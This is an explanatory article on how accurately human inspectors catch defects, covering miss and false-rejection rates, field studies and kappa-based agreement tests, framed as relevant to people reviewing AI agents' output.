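# How accurate human inspectors are, and what that means for human review of AI agents' work

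## What full inspection is and how its errors are counted

Visual inspection is the examination of a product by a person, mainly by eye, to find defects before the product moves to the next stage of assembly or to a customer. In full inspection, also known as 100 percent inspection, the inspector looks at every item, not just a sample, and rejects the defective ones. Makers of castings and injectable medicines rely on visual inspection. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, lists airport baggage screening and aircraft maintenance among the other fields where inspection errors can have very serious consequences. *Good Practices in Visual Inspection*, a report by Drury and Watson (2002) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, also counts some checks by touch as visual inspection, such as sliding a rag along an aircraft's control cable to find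 out whether it snags on a frayed strand.

Inspectors make two kinds of error: they pass defective items and they reject good ones. Anyone who runs an inspection, or decides how far to rely on one, needs to count the two separately, dividing the defective items passed by all defective items and the good items rejected by all good items. The most natural summary, the percentage of verdicts that were correct, is close to useless for measuring either error.

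The same arithmetic applies to the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks and hand over the result. A person who reads each result and either approves it or sends it back is doing full inspection, often for silent defects, which are errors that no failed test or other visible sign reveals. The protection this review gives depends on how many of those errors the reviewer catches and how much good work the reviewer also sends back.

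### Inspecting a vial

Visible particles in a glass vial of injectable medicine can endanger the patient, as the FDA, the US drug regulator, warned in draft guidance in December 2021. The pharmacopoeias, the official books of standards for medicines, therefore require manufacturers to inspect every container and remove those with particles, according to ECA's *Dealing with Particulate Findings in 100% Visual Inspection*.

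According to *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide to inspecting injections and infusions, the inspector should work under a light of at least 2,000 lux, with the room lighting turned down if possible. They look at each vial for about five seconds against a white background and another five against a black one, turning it slowly so that any particles swirl up but no air bubbles form. They then accept or reject the vial. At ten seconds each, looking at 10,000 vials takes nearly 28 hours.

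Drury and Watson divide every inspection task into five steps: initiate, access, search, decision and response. For the vial, initiating means reading the instructions and checking the lamp. Access means putting the right vial in the right position under the light. During search, the inspector looks over the glass, stopper and liquid for anything suspect. During decision, the inspector judges whether anything found is bad enough to reject the vial. The response is to put the vial in the correct tray and record any defect.

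Each step can fail in its own ways. The lamp may be too dim. A vial may never reach the inspector, or the inspector may crack it in handling. The inspector may never look at the particle, or may see it and mistake it for a harmless mark. An inspector who finds a crack and correctly decides to reject the vial may still put it in the wrong tray. Any of these failures can let a defective vial through, and all are counted as the same kind of error. Most of the research concerns search and decision.

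In *Modeling the Inspection Task*, Schorn splits the decision about castings further, into two steps. The inspector first has to recognise what the thing is, such as an inclusion (a bit of foreign material in the metal), which depends on knowing what defects look like. The inspector then judges whether it is acceptable, which depends on a standard.

That standard has to define both what counts as a defect and how closely to look. The Federal Aviation Administration defines four levels of aircraft inspection, from a walk around the aircraft at ground level to an intensive examination that may require taking parts of it apart. Drury and Watson found that manufacturers use other labels and definitions, some of which conflict. If a crack can't be seen on a walkaround, missing it is an error only if the job called for a closer inspection, so a claim about accuracy means little without a specified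 level of inspection.

Full inspection also differs from acceptance sampling, in which an inspector examines a sample of items to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineering, makes this distinction by calling visual inspection a manufacturing step that removes defects, not an assessment. Makers of injectable medicines use both methods. In Shabushnig's (2022) process diagram, acceptance sampling comes after the 100 percent inspection.

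### Four outcomes

Suppose a batch holds 10,000 vials, of which 200 are defective, with one defect each. The inspector rejects 80 percent of the defective vials, a figure people often quote for human inspectors, and 5 percent of the good ones. Five percent is plausible, since Posset and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 5 to 10 percent on false rejects when a plant qualifies an inspector. Every vial ends up in one of four cells, depending on whether it is defective and whether the inspector rejects it.

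| | Vial is defective | Vial is good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector rejects it | Detection: 160 | False rejection: 490 | 650 |
| Inspector accepts it | Miss: 40 | Correct acceptance: 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The basic rates come from the columns. The defect rate is the share of incoming items that are defective, here 200 in 10,000, or 2 percent. The detection rate is the share of defective items that the inspector rejects, 160 in 200, or 80 percent. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate, or 20 percent. The false rejection rate is the share of good items that the inspector rejects, 490 in 9,800, or 5 percent.

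An escape is a defect that remains after all checks. If the inspector is the last check, all 40 misses are escapes. If a later test catches 10 of them, only 30 are escapes, but the inspector's miss rate is still 20 percent.

These outcomes also have other names. Signal detection theory, which describes how observers tell a signal from noise, calls a detection a "hit" and a false rejection a "false alarm". Engineers who test materials use the term "probability of detection". The labels "Type 1 error" and "Type 2 error" are best avoided, because writers on inspection use them in opposite senses. In *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control*, a Type 1 error is a good item classed as defective, which is the normal usage in quality control, but in a table that Drury and Watson reproduce from a materials testing handbook, it is a miss. A reader who doesn't check the definition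 could mistake a false rejection rate for a miss rate.

### Why "percent correct" misleads

The inspector in the example gave the right verdict on 160 defective vials and 9,310 good ones, so 94.7 percent of the verdicts were correct. An inspector who accepted every vial without looking would score higher, at 98 percent, by being right about all 9,800 good ones while catching none of the defective ones.

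The trouble is in the weights. Write p for the defect rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false rejection rate, all as fractions. Then

percent correct = 100 × [p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − F)].

When p is 0.02, the detection rate makes up 2 percent of the weighting in percent correct, and the share of good items accepted makes up the other 98 percent. If the detection rate fell from 80 percent to 40 percent, 120 defective vials would get through instead of 40, but percent correct would fall only from 94.7 to 93.9. Reducing false rejections from 5 percent to about 4.2 percent would make up the difference. The problem gets worse as defects become rarer. When one item in a thousand is defective, an inspector who accepts everything is correct 99.9 percent of the time.

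For the same reason, an inspector's "error rate" is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. The denominator could be all items, the defective items or the good items, which in the example give rates of 5.3 percent, 20 percent and 5 percent respectively.

### What leaves the inspection station

The customer sees only the accepted items, and the person who empties the reject bin sees only the rejects, so each needs to read across one row of the table.

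Of the 9,350 accepted vials, 40 are defective, so inspection has cut the share of defective vials from 2 percent to 0.43 percent. Whether that is low enough depends on the product. Someone who later checks 100 of the accepted vials at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding no defects, even if they would recognize every defective vial they drew.

Of the 650 rejected vials, 160 are truly bad, which is about 25 percent. Three rejects in four are good product. That may look like a sign of a poor inspector, yet this one is wrong about only one good vial in twenty. There are simply 49 times as many good vials as defective ones. The general formulas are

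share of accepted items that are defective = p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

share of rejected items that are truly defective = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F].

Both depend on the defect rate p, so the same inspector with the same D and F produces a different mix of good and defective items when the incoming batch changes. At a defect rate of 0.2 percent, and assuming that D and F hold steady (they may not when defects become rare), the inspector catches 16 defective vials and rejects 499 good ones, so only 3 percent of the rejects are defective. Inspection can still be useful when most rejects are good. Statistical Engineering's *False Positives* works through a similar case with a defect rate of 0.3 percent and a detection rate of 90 percent. About 97 percent of the positive calls are wrong, but 99.967 percent of what passes is sound, up from 99.7 percent before inspection.

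The row totals are also the only figures that a production line generates by itself. The plant knows that it rejected 650 vials, or 6.5 percent, and it is tempting to take that for the defect rate, which is really 2 percent. A stricter inspector on the next shift would push the reject rate up with no change in the product. If the plant has measured D and F separately, it can correct for this:

defect rate = (reject rate − F) / (D − F) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02.

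The correction is unreliable when defects are rare, because nearly all the rejects are then false and a small error in F causes a large error in the estimated defect rate. If the plant had believed that F was 6 percent when it was 5, it would have estimated the defect rate at about 0.7 percent. D also cannot be calculated from the rejected vials alone, because the missed defects are among the 9,350 vials that passed.

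How many false rejections are worth accepting depends on how much harm each one does compared with a missed defect, and the two usually differ greatly. In aviation, Drury and Watson note, a missed crack can lead to structural or engine failure, while a false alarm leads to a repeated inspection or the needless removal of a part. In the vial example, inspection prevents 160 defective vials from going out and wastes 490 good ones. Leaving wages aside, it is worthwhile if one defective vial reaching a customer does more harm than throwing away about three good ones, which is easily true for most medicines.

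### Defective items and defects

So far each defective vial has had exactly one defect. Real items can have several, and then "80 percent detection" has two meanings.

If 50 defective parts have one defect each and another 50 have two, there are 150 defects in 100 parts. An inspector who rejects 80 of the parts, and stops examining each one at the first defect, detects 80 percent of the defective parts but only 53 percent of the defects (80 of 150). If rejected parts are scrapped, only the rate by part matters. If they are repaired, the rate by defect matters a great deal, because the repairer fixes the defects on the list and may leave the other one in the part. Schorn advises inspecting the whole part before deciding what to do with it for much the same reason. A later inspection may reveal more defects, or one so serious that the part must be scrapped and the repair was wasted.

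In *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, See (2014) asked inspectors to give a verdict on foil tabs used in safety-critical components and to list every defect on each tab. The list is useful even when only the verdict matters, because an inspector may reject a torn tab for a harmless crease and never notice the tear. Counted by item, that is a detection, although the inspector missed the tab's only defect. A count by item can also give false alarms as a percentage of good items. A count by defect has to give them per item inspected, because nobody can count all the places on a tab where there might have been a tear but wasn't.

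A single detection rate is also an average over the defects in the batch. Suppose half of the 200 defective vials have an obvious crack, which the inspector catches 95 percent of the time, and half have a small particle, which the inspector catches 65 percent of the time. The overall rate is 80 percent, and 35 of the 40 misses are particles. If the next batch has 50 cracks and 150 particles, the overall rate falls to 72.5 percent, even though the inspector catches each type of defect as often as before. Materials engineers handle this by plotting the probability of detection against crack length. Drug makers sort defects into critical, major and minor, and Posset and colleagues propose requiring new inspectors to find every critical defect in the qualification test but only a preset share of the major ones.

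### Appearance and measurement

Everything above concerns what quality engineers call "attributes" inspection, where the inspector looks for discrete blemishes and gives a verdict. "Variables" inspection means measuring a physical quantity, such as a diameter, with a gauge. Drury, in his contribution to the paper by See and colleagues, regards repetitive measurement as the obvious place for machines to replace people, since machines are faster and more accurate at it.

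Measurements also provide more information than accept-or-reject decisions. If the average diameter of a run of parts has moved toward the limit, an engineer can tell that defects will become more common before any part fails. The engineer couldn't tell this from a list of accepted parts.

The boundary between the two is blurred because many blemishes are acceptable up to a certain size. On the foil tabs that See used, a fold in the foil beyond the lead could be acceptable or rejectable, depending on its size. An inspector who judges that fold by eye is estimating a length without a gauge, and two careful inspectors can disagree about a borderline fold even when both see it clearly.

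## The evidence behind the 80 percent figure

In the vial example, the inspector caught 80 percent of the defective vials because that is the customary round number for human inspectors. The figure is good enough for an example but only a rough guess for a real inspection. Researchers have measured detection rates from 8 to 100 percent, and much of the difference comes from the task and the defect. The figure's history is also less clear than its wide use suggests.

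### Where the number came from

Studies of inspectors' mistakes go back to at least 1935, when Joseph Juran, one of the founders of modern quality control, published "Inspectors' Errors in Quality Control." Jacobson's study of inspector accuracy followed in 1952, and in 1961 McCornack reviewed the literature for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons. Later writers tend to cite more recent work. For example, See and colleagues credit a 1975 work by Drury and Fox with the finding that most inspection tasks have error rates of 20 to 30 percent.

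See had already found the same range in *Visual inspection*, a 2012 literature review from Sandia National Laboratories. Slides by See from 2014 summarise the review's findings from research since the 1950s: error rates of 20 to 30 percent are common, inspectors miss defects more often than they wrongly reject good items, and inspectors differ greatly from one another. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015) compares the results of a new experiment with an "industry average of 80%".

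An error rate of 20 to 30 percent differs slightly from an average detection rate of 80 percent. It means inspectors are right 70 to 80 percent of the time, so 80 is the top of the range and 75 is the middle. The error rate may also include good items that inspectors rejected, whereas the 80 percent in See's comparison is a share of defective items only.

The 20 to 30 percent range was not meant to cover every inspection either. See and colleagues also cite Swain and Guttmann (1983) for a minimum error rate of 1 in 1,000, which is 200 to 300 times lower and applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Checking whether a bottle has a cap might count as very simple, unlike looking for a hairline crack.

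Juran's name often comes up in this connection, with a different number. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, a blog post on quality management, credits him with the view that full inspection is about 87 percent effective, but gives no reference. The difference from 80 percent is bigger than it looks, since it means 13 misses in every 100 defects and not 20. The post also attributes a formula to Juran:

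accuracy = true defects found / (true defects found + defects missed).

This formula gives the share of defects that the inspector detects. The number of missed defects comes from a second inspection, and the check inspector misses some too. Suppose there are 100 defects, the inspector finds 80, and the check inspector finds 12 of the remaining 20. The formula gives 80 / 92, or 87 percent, for an inspector whose true detection rate is 80 percent. Re-inspection overstates accuracy in this way whenever the check inspector overlooks some of the same defects, though there is no evidence that Juran's figure arose this way. The formula also leaves out false rejections, so an inspector who rejected every item would score 100 percent.

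### How an average turned into a ceiling

Blondheim (2021) writes in *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* that people can identify 50 to 80 percent of defective machined products. He cites six sources, including Juran's handbook. Juran is also cited for the 87 percent figure, which is above this range.

Blondheim writes about castings and worries that machine learning models trained on inspectors' verdicts will learn the inspectors' mistakes. He says a plant needs considerable training to reach the top of the range, including thorough knowledge of the defects, planned paths for scanning each part and proper lighting. Many manufacturers don't make that effort, so he expects their results to fall near the bottom. He treats 80 percent as what well-trained people achieve in good conditions, whereas See treats it as the industry average.

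Inspectors can catch more or less than 80 percent of defects. See's inspectors averaged more than that, and people looking for conspicuous defects have found every one, so the measurements don't support telling a factory that its people catch "at best 80 percent". In several of the experiments below, inspectors caught less than 80 percent.

Blondheim's range also refers to defective products in one passage and to defects in another. These are different measures when parts have several defects.

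Some of the numbers in circulation are estimates rather than measurements. Stallard estimated the probabilities of the two types of inspection error for cast metal surfaces at 35 and 40 percent, and at 18 and 30 percent in the best case. These estimates come from a model based on earlier experiments and the modellers' own expertise, and they may well be realistic.

### The Sandia experiment

See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons enterprise examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect, partly to find out whether the usual reliability figures hold for nuclear weapons parts. Nobody had tested this before.

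The test conditions were favourable. According to the slides, See recruited people who had routinely inspected parts for at least a year, and trained them to 90 percent accuracy on the task before the test. The inspectors spent about a minute on each foil tab, rating their confidence in the verdict and talking through their reasoning as they worked. They reported that their everyday inspection job was more demanding than the experiment.

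The 140 parts probably included some tabs more than once. The slides describe 100 tabs, followed by a second stage in which each inspector examined 40 of them that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. If the published total combines the two stages, more than a quarter of the verdicts were on tabs that another inspector had already found difficult.

The inspectors rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, but also 35 percent of the good ones. See concluded that the detection rate was not vastly better than the industry average, and that the inspectors had achieved it with a scrap rate not typical of visual inspection.

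With See's rates, the inspector of the earlier batch of 10,000 vials would catch 170 defective vials instead of 160, but throw away 3,430 good ones instead of 490. Catching ten more defective vials would mean discarding 2,940 more good ones, or 294 for each extra detection. Anyone can catch more defects by rejecting more items, so the 85 percent doesn't prove that these inspectors were better at telling good tabs from bad than the people whose results produced the 80 percent average.

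The result also differs from the common finding that inspectors err mainly by missing defects. These inspectors wrongly rejected good parts at more than twice the rate at which they passed defective ones. They may have been cautious because they inspect nuclear weapons parts for a living, or because they knew they were being tested. See's published summary doesn't show which explanation is right.

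Accuracy also varied by defect type, from about 10 percent to about 90 percent in the slides. In April 2014, when 45 inspectors had taken part, See presented this range as preliminary and warned that it might change. Even if the final range was somewhat narrower, the overall 85 percent would be a poor guide to the chance of finding any one kind of defect. The eight kinds included tears in the foil, folds, ragged edges and fingerprints, and there is no reason to expect people to notice them equally well.

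### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes a test much closer to ordinary work. Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days in a hangar in Albuquerque, doing ten inspection tasks. Nine were on a real Boeing 737 that had developed cracks and corrosion in service. For the tenth, they examined manufactured panels with cracks of known length extending from under the rivet heads.

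The panels had 117 cracks long enough to be visible. The best inspector found 77 of them and the worst found 22. On average, the inspectors found 46 percent, or a little over 48 percent excluding one who mostly marked whole rivets instead of individual cracks. At the 382 sites without a crack, the inspectors made between 2 and 40 false calls each. They generally wanted an eddy-current test, which finds cracks electrically, before anyone took action, so a false call would have led to a further test but not necessarily a repair.

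One of the tasks on the aircraft included 98 tie-clips in the upper part of the fuselage, 24 of them cracked. Eleven of the same inspectors did this task. Each found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips and made 1 to 12 false calls on the 74 sound ones. On average they found 70 percent of the cracked clips, compared with 46 percent when nearly the same group looked for cracks in a different part.

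The inspectors also ranked differently on the aircraft than on the panels. The man who found the most cracks on the panels found the fewest flaws on the aircraft, only 10 of the 64 on the researchers' list. The man who found the fewest on the panels tied for the most on the aircraft, with 34. An employer who tested them only on the panels would have misjudged both. The Federal Aviation Administration attributes the first man's poor result on the aircraft to his dislike of uncomfortable positions and his failure to get his eyes close enough to the structure. It says the second man probably did badly on the panels because he expected cracks to look different.

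Even the aircraft scores are too high. Most of the 64 flaws were on the list because at least one of the twelve inspectors had reported them, so a crack that all twelve missed wouldn't lower anyone's score.

An inspector could miss a crack because he saw no reason to look for it. All twelve inspectors reported a 4.5-inch crack that had broken a fuselage frame in two. (See's summary of the literature includes the claim that no defect is detected by all inspectors, which is evidently too strong.) Only three reported a clearly visible crack of about 0.7 inches, some five inches above the break. At least one inspector deliberately moved on, remarking that the whole frame would need splicing anyway, but the scoring still counted the smaller crack as a miss.

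Crack length predicted detection well on uniform panels and hardly at all on a real aircraft, where cracks lay in all sorts of places. On the panels, the length of crack that an inspector would find 90 percent of the time ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 inches for eleven of the twelve inspectors, and was 0.91 inches for the other. With everyone's results combined, the length that gave an even chance of detection was 0.13 inches, and the estimate was precise. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to the assorted cracks on the aircraft, their estimate of that even-chance length was 4.5 inches, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 72 inches.

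The Federal Aviation Administration warns against using these results to judge aircraft safety, because many of the cracks were smaller than those that maintenance schedules rely on inspectors to find. In its view, the better question is often how anyone found such obscure cracks. The detection rate in any such test depends partly on which defects the experimenter chose.

In a follow-up with the same panels, 12 other inspectors found 50 percent of the cracks, close to the first group's result. Twelve mechanics and other maintenance workers found 45 percent. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between individual inspectors.

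### Engine blades and the spread between defects

Aust, Pons and Mitrovic (2021) found the sharpest contrasts between types of defect, in *Evaluation of Influence Factors on the Visual Inspection Performance*. They showed 137 photographs of aircraft engine blades to 50 people who worked in an engine repair shop as inspectors, engineers or assembly operators. Most of the photographs showed single blades, as an inspector would see them on a bench, and the other 19 were stills from a borescope, a camera on a tube that lets an inspector look inside an assembled engine. Participants circled any defects they found, with no time limit.

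The headline results are 82.6 percent correct verdicts for the single blades and 63.8 percent for the borescope stills. The 82.6 percent is not a detection rate, though it could easily be mistaken for one because it is close to 80 percent.

Detection rates varied too much by type of defect for any single figure to represent them usefully. The participants found every nick, 95.5 percent of tears and 89 percent of curled blade tips, but only 19 percent of dents on the blade surface, 11 percent of cracks and 8 percent of blocked cooling holes. A repair shop that assumed 80 percent for every type would underestimate the detection rate for nicks and overestimate the rate for cracks about sevenfold.

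Severity and angle of view also made a large difference. Participants detected 72 percent of the mildest defects and 99 percent of the most severe. From one of the eight angles tested, they found only 10 percent of defects such as nicks, where material is missing from an edge, but 98 percent of surface defects such as dents. They had often missed dents in the comparison of defect types, so how hard dents are to see depends on the viewing angle.

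The participants also rejected many good blades. In a test of background colours, they rejected 78 percent of the good blades on a green background and 52 percent on a yellow one. The test used just four images per colour, at most two of them showing good blades, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Aust and colleagues suggest several reasons for the high rejection rates. People in aviation tend to remove a part when in doubt, the participants knew that someone was recording their performance, and 53 of the 80 blades used were defective, far more than in a normal day's work.

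Two experts, one in bench inspection and one in borescope inspection, judged what the "true" condition of each blade was. A participant who disagreed with them was marked wrong.

### A refinery under time pressure

*Evaluation of expert skills in refinery patrol inspection* (Takamido, Kurihara and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest overall result for experienced inspectors. Refinery inspectors walk through the plant every day looking for leaks and corrosion. The researchers built part of a refinery in virtual reality and gave people ten trials of two minutes each to find defects. Six of the trials contained nine defects in total, and the other four contained none.

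Six professional inspectors found an average of 2.7 of the nine defects, or 30 percent. Three engineers who knew the plant well but had little inspection experience found one each. Takamido and colleagues give the experts' detection rate as roughly 19 to 41 percent. That range is the average plus or minus one standard deviation, not the lowest and highest scores. With only nine defects, each one found raises an inspector's detection rate by 11 percentage points.

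These inspectors would surely do better in a real refinery. They told the researchers that defects were harder to find in the simulation than at work, and they couldn't use hearing, smell or touch. Two minutes may also have been too little time. The result is useful mainly as a warning that experienced people can fall far below 80 percent in bad enough conditions.

### The measurements side by side

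The experiments vary too much for their average to mean anything. The table's percentages for the Boeing 737 tasks are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Sample | Detection | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil tabs for nuclear weapons (See) | 82 inspectors, 140 parts | 85% of defective parts | 35% of good parts |
| Cracks at rivets on test panels (Federal Aviation Administration) | 12 inspectors, 117 cracks | 19% to 66% of cracks, average 46% | 0.5% to 10.5% of crack-free sites, average 3% |
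| Cracked tie-clips in a Boeing 737 (Federal Aviation Administration) | 11 inspectors, 98 clips, 24 cracked | 50% to 88% of cracked clips, average 70% | 1% to 16% of sound clips, average 4% |
| Photographs of engine blades (Aust and colleagues) | 50 practitioners, 137 images | 8% to 100%, depending on the type of defect | 52% to 78% of good blades in the colour test |
| Leaks in a virtual refinery, two-minute limit (Takamido and colleagues) | 6 inspectors, 9 defects | 30% of defects on average | – |
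| Machined products (Blondheim) | Range quoted from earlier sources | 50% to 80% of defective products | – |

Other results fall within the same broad range. In a 1969 experiment with a complex product, some of it simulated, inspectors caught 85 percent of the defects in a lot that was 30 percent defective. See and colleagues mention detection of around 50 percent in liquid penetrant testing, where a dye makes surface cracks visible and a person interprets the marks. Takamido and colleagues put the results of earlier inspection studies at about 50 to 90 percent. For aviation maintenance alone, Aust and colleagues cite rates of 42 to 87 percent.

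Defects were also far more common in most of the experiments than they usually are in factories. About a quarter of the tie-clips had cracks, and two-thirds of the engine blades were defective. When defects are rare, people tend to miss a larger share of them. The participants also knew that researchers would score them, which probably made them more careful. An inspector on an ordinary shift might therefore do worse than the table suggests, though familiarity with the product would help.

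### Using the figure

The 80 percent rule is most useful to people who would otherwise assume 100 percent. According to See and colleagues, the engineers who design a product too often write its inspection procedure as well, wrongly assuming that inspectors will catch everything. In the vial example, they would plan for no escapes when there might be 40. A planner with no data who assumes 80 percent is much closer to the truth.

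The 80 percent figure should be treated as provisional. It makes sense to repeat the calculation at 50 percent, a rate that the Boeing 737 results show is quite possible for competent people. The number of missed vials then rises from 40 to 100 of 200. If the plan is still acceptable, the exact detection rate may not matter much. If it isn't, someone needs to measure the inspectors' detection rate before relying on them. Where one type of defect is much more dangerous than the rest, the calculation has to use the rate for that defect. At the 11 percent that Aust and colleagues found for cracks in engine blades, inspectors would miss 178 of 200 defective items.

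The 80 percent rule is a bad basis for comparing people with machines. If a camera finds 90 percent of the defects in its maker's test set, that doesn't show it is better than inspectors who found 80 percent of different defects in different products, particularly if nobody has stated how many good items each rejected. The rule is an even weaker guide to how well people review AI agents' work, since none of these inspectors read code or checked the reasoning in a report.

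## Measuring your own inspectors with items of known condition

A plant that needs a better estimate of its inspectors' accuracy than 80 percent can give them items of known condition and count their mistakes. Quality engineers call this an attribute agreement study. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the work goes into choosing the items.

*Measurement Systems Analysis* (Down, Czubak and colleagues, 2010) describes a version of this test that Chrysler, Ford and General Motors approved for their suppliers. In its worked example, three inspectors each judge 50 parts three times with a go/no-go gauge, a tool that shows only whether a part is within its size limits. The same steps work when inspectors judge by eye alone.

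### Setting up the study

The first step is to collect items that cover every kind of defect that matters, from the obvious to the barely rejectable, along with good items, some of which look suspicious. In the worked example, a good part had to measure between 0.45 and 0.55. The team took about a quarter of the parts from near the lower limit and another quarter from near the upper one, because those parts cause trouble. The verdicts conflicted on 11 of the 50 parts, and all 11 measured within 0.016 of a limit. If the team had used only clear cases, all three inspectors would have scored 100 percent.

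A random sample from a well-run line may contain no borderline parts, so Down and colleagues suggest adding some to make what they call a "salted sample". Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same sample or from samples of similar difficulty.

Next, someone has to establish the true condition of each item, preferably with a better method than the one under test. For a dimension, that can be a measuring machine. For a scratch or a stain, the best method may be a panel of experts, who should at least judge separately, with good light and plenty of time. If the experts can't agree on an item, the plant's standard is unclear, and testing the inspectors won't clarify it. Dropping the disputed items, though, makes the test easier than the real job.

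The organisers then label the items with codes that mean nothing to the inspectors. Quality Training Portal, a training company, stresses that only the people running the study must be able to tell from the codes which parts are bad. Even a smudge on a label can let an inspector recognise an item in the second round and repeat the earlier verdict from memory.

Finally, several inspectors judge every item at least twice, in a new random order each time, without seeing their own earlier verdicts or anyone else's. They should have the same light, tools and time as in their normal work. Quality Training Portal sets a minimum of 20 items, two inspectors and two judgements of each item per inspector. In *Example of Attribute Agreement Analysis*, from the statistics program Minitab, four people rate 50 fabric samples twice. Twenty items may be enough to show that two inspectors apply different standards,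 but they are far too few to measure anyone's detection rate.

### Scoring the verdicts

ISO's *Selected illustrations of attribute agreement analysis* (2010) compares the verdicts in four ways: each inspector with themselves, the inspectors with one another, each inspector with the known condition, and all the inspectors together with the known condition.

Repeatability is the share of items on which an inspector gives the same verdict every time. Reproducibility is the share on which different inspectors give the same verdict, and studies usually require all of them to agree on every try. Agreement with the standard is the share of items on which the verdicts match the known condition.

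The last of these can be counted in two ways that give different results. In the worked example, Inspector A was right in 142 of 150 judgements, or 95 percent, but was right on all three tries for only 42 of the 50 parts, or 84 percent. Down and colleagues report the 84 percent. Adding a fourth try could lower that figure but not raise it, even if A judged just as well as before.

None of these scores replaces the detection rate and the false rejection rate, which the same data provide at no extra cost.

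### Cohen's kappa

Two inspectors who accept nearly everything will agree on nearly everything, even if they hand out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two inspectors would agree if each kept their own reject rate but chose the items at random. In the worked example, Inspector A rejected 50 times in 150 and Inspector B 47 times. By chance, both would reject 10.4 percent of the time (0.333 × 0.313) and both would accept 45.8 percent of the time (0.667 × 0.687), so chance agreement is 56.2 percent. They agreed 141 times in 150, or 94 percent, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562) = 0.86.

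A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa works for three or more inspectors. It uses the average agreement over all pairs of verdicts and calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled verdicts. If inspectors grade items from 1 to 5, a weighted kappa is more suitable, because ordinary kappa treats 4 versus 5 as just as large a disagreement as 1 versus 5.

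As a rule of thumb, Down and colleagues take kappa values above 0.75 to indicate good to excellent agreement and values below 0.40 to indicate poor agreement. *Drones Flying in Warehouses* (Trindade, 2022), a talk on testing label-reading drones by the same method, uses the same cut-offs and calls everything between them "good". On another common scale, from Landis and Koch (1977), values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". A kappa of 0.5 is therefore "good" on Trindade's scale but "moderate" on Landis and Koch's.

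Down and colleagues also list limits for the other scores. The table sets them beside the results of the three inspectors.

| | Right on all three tries | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Kappa against the known condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | 84% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 0.88 |
| Inspector B | 90% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.92 |
| Inspector C | 80% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 0.77 |
| Top grade | 90% or more | 2% or less | 5% or less | Above 0.75 |
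| Bottom grade | Below 80% | Above 5% | Above 10% | Below 0.40 |

All three inspectors get the top grade on kappa but the bottom grade on miss rate. A plant that looked only at kappa would have approved Inspector C, who passed one in eight of the defective parts.

Down and colleagues call these limits heuristic, based on people's beliefs about what will pass as acceptable, and say the real criterion should be the risk to the customer. A limit of 2 percent on the miss rate may be needlessly strict for scuffs on packaging and much too lax for cracks in a turbine disc.

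### What happens to kappa when defects are rare

Suppose two inspectors each look at the same 1,000 items and each reject 10, with no overlap. They disagree on 20 items and agree on 980, which is 98 percent. Chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, so

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = −0.01.

Kappa is less misleading here than the 98 percent agreement, which comes almost entirely from items both inspectors passed. They didn't agree on a single reject. Quality Magazine calls kappa essential for this reason, since someone who relies on raw agreement can put an unreliable inspection into production.

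But kappa can't show what is wrong, because it is −0.01 in two very different cases. If there were 20 defective items, each inspector found half of them and rejected nothing good. If there were 10, one inspector may have been perfect and the other useless. Kappa is also unstable, because so few items affect it. It rises by about 0.1 for each item that both inspectors reject instead of only one, so five shared rejects out of 10 would take it to 0.49.

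Kappa also changes with the defect rate, even when the inspectors' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two inspectors, like the one in the vial example, each catch 80 percent of defective vials and reject 5 percent of good ones, and their errors are independent. On a test set that is half defective, they agree on 79 percent of the vials and kappa is 0.58, which is moderate. On the ordinary batch, where 2 percent are defective, they agree on 90 percent, but kappa is 0.18, which is poor. Kappa on a test set therefore doesn't predict kappa on the line, and a plant shouldn't apply the same threshold to sets with different shares of defects.

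### How many defective items the set needs

A Lean Journey gives the full form of Juran's accuracy formula as

accuracy = (d − k) / (d − k + b),

where d is the number of defects the inspector reported, k is the number of good units the inspector rejected and b is the number of defects the inspector missed. Subtracting k from d leaves the true defects found. The formula mixes defects with units, so it works only if each item counts once. With a known-condition test set, the organisers know b exactly and don't have to rely on a second inspector's count.

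Suppose the set contains 30 defective items and the inspector rejects 32 items, 8 of them good. Then d is 32, k is 8, b is 6, and accuracy is 24 / 30, or 80 percent.

That 80 percent is only an estimate, and a rough one. Even if the inspector's true detection rate stayed fixed, another 30 defects of the same kinds would probably give a different score. Wilson's method gives a range of plausible true rates. For x detections among n defective items, with r = x / n and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the limits are

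[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For an inspector who found 24 out of 30 defective items, the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 63 to 90 percent. In the batch with 200 defective vials, this inspector might miss anywhere from 20 to 74. The inspector could be very good or fairly poor, and you can't tell from this test whether a colleague who found 21 is worse.

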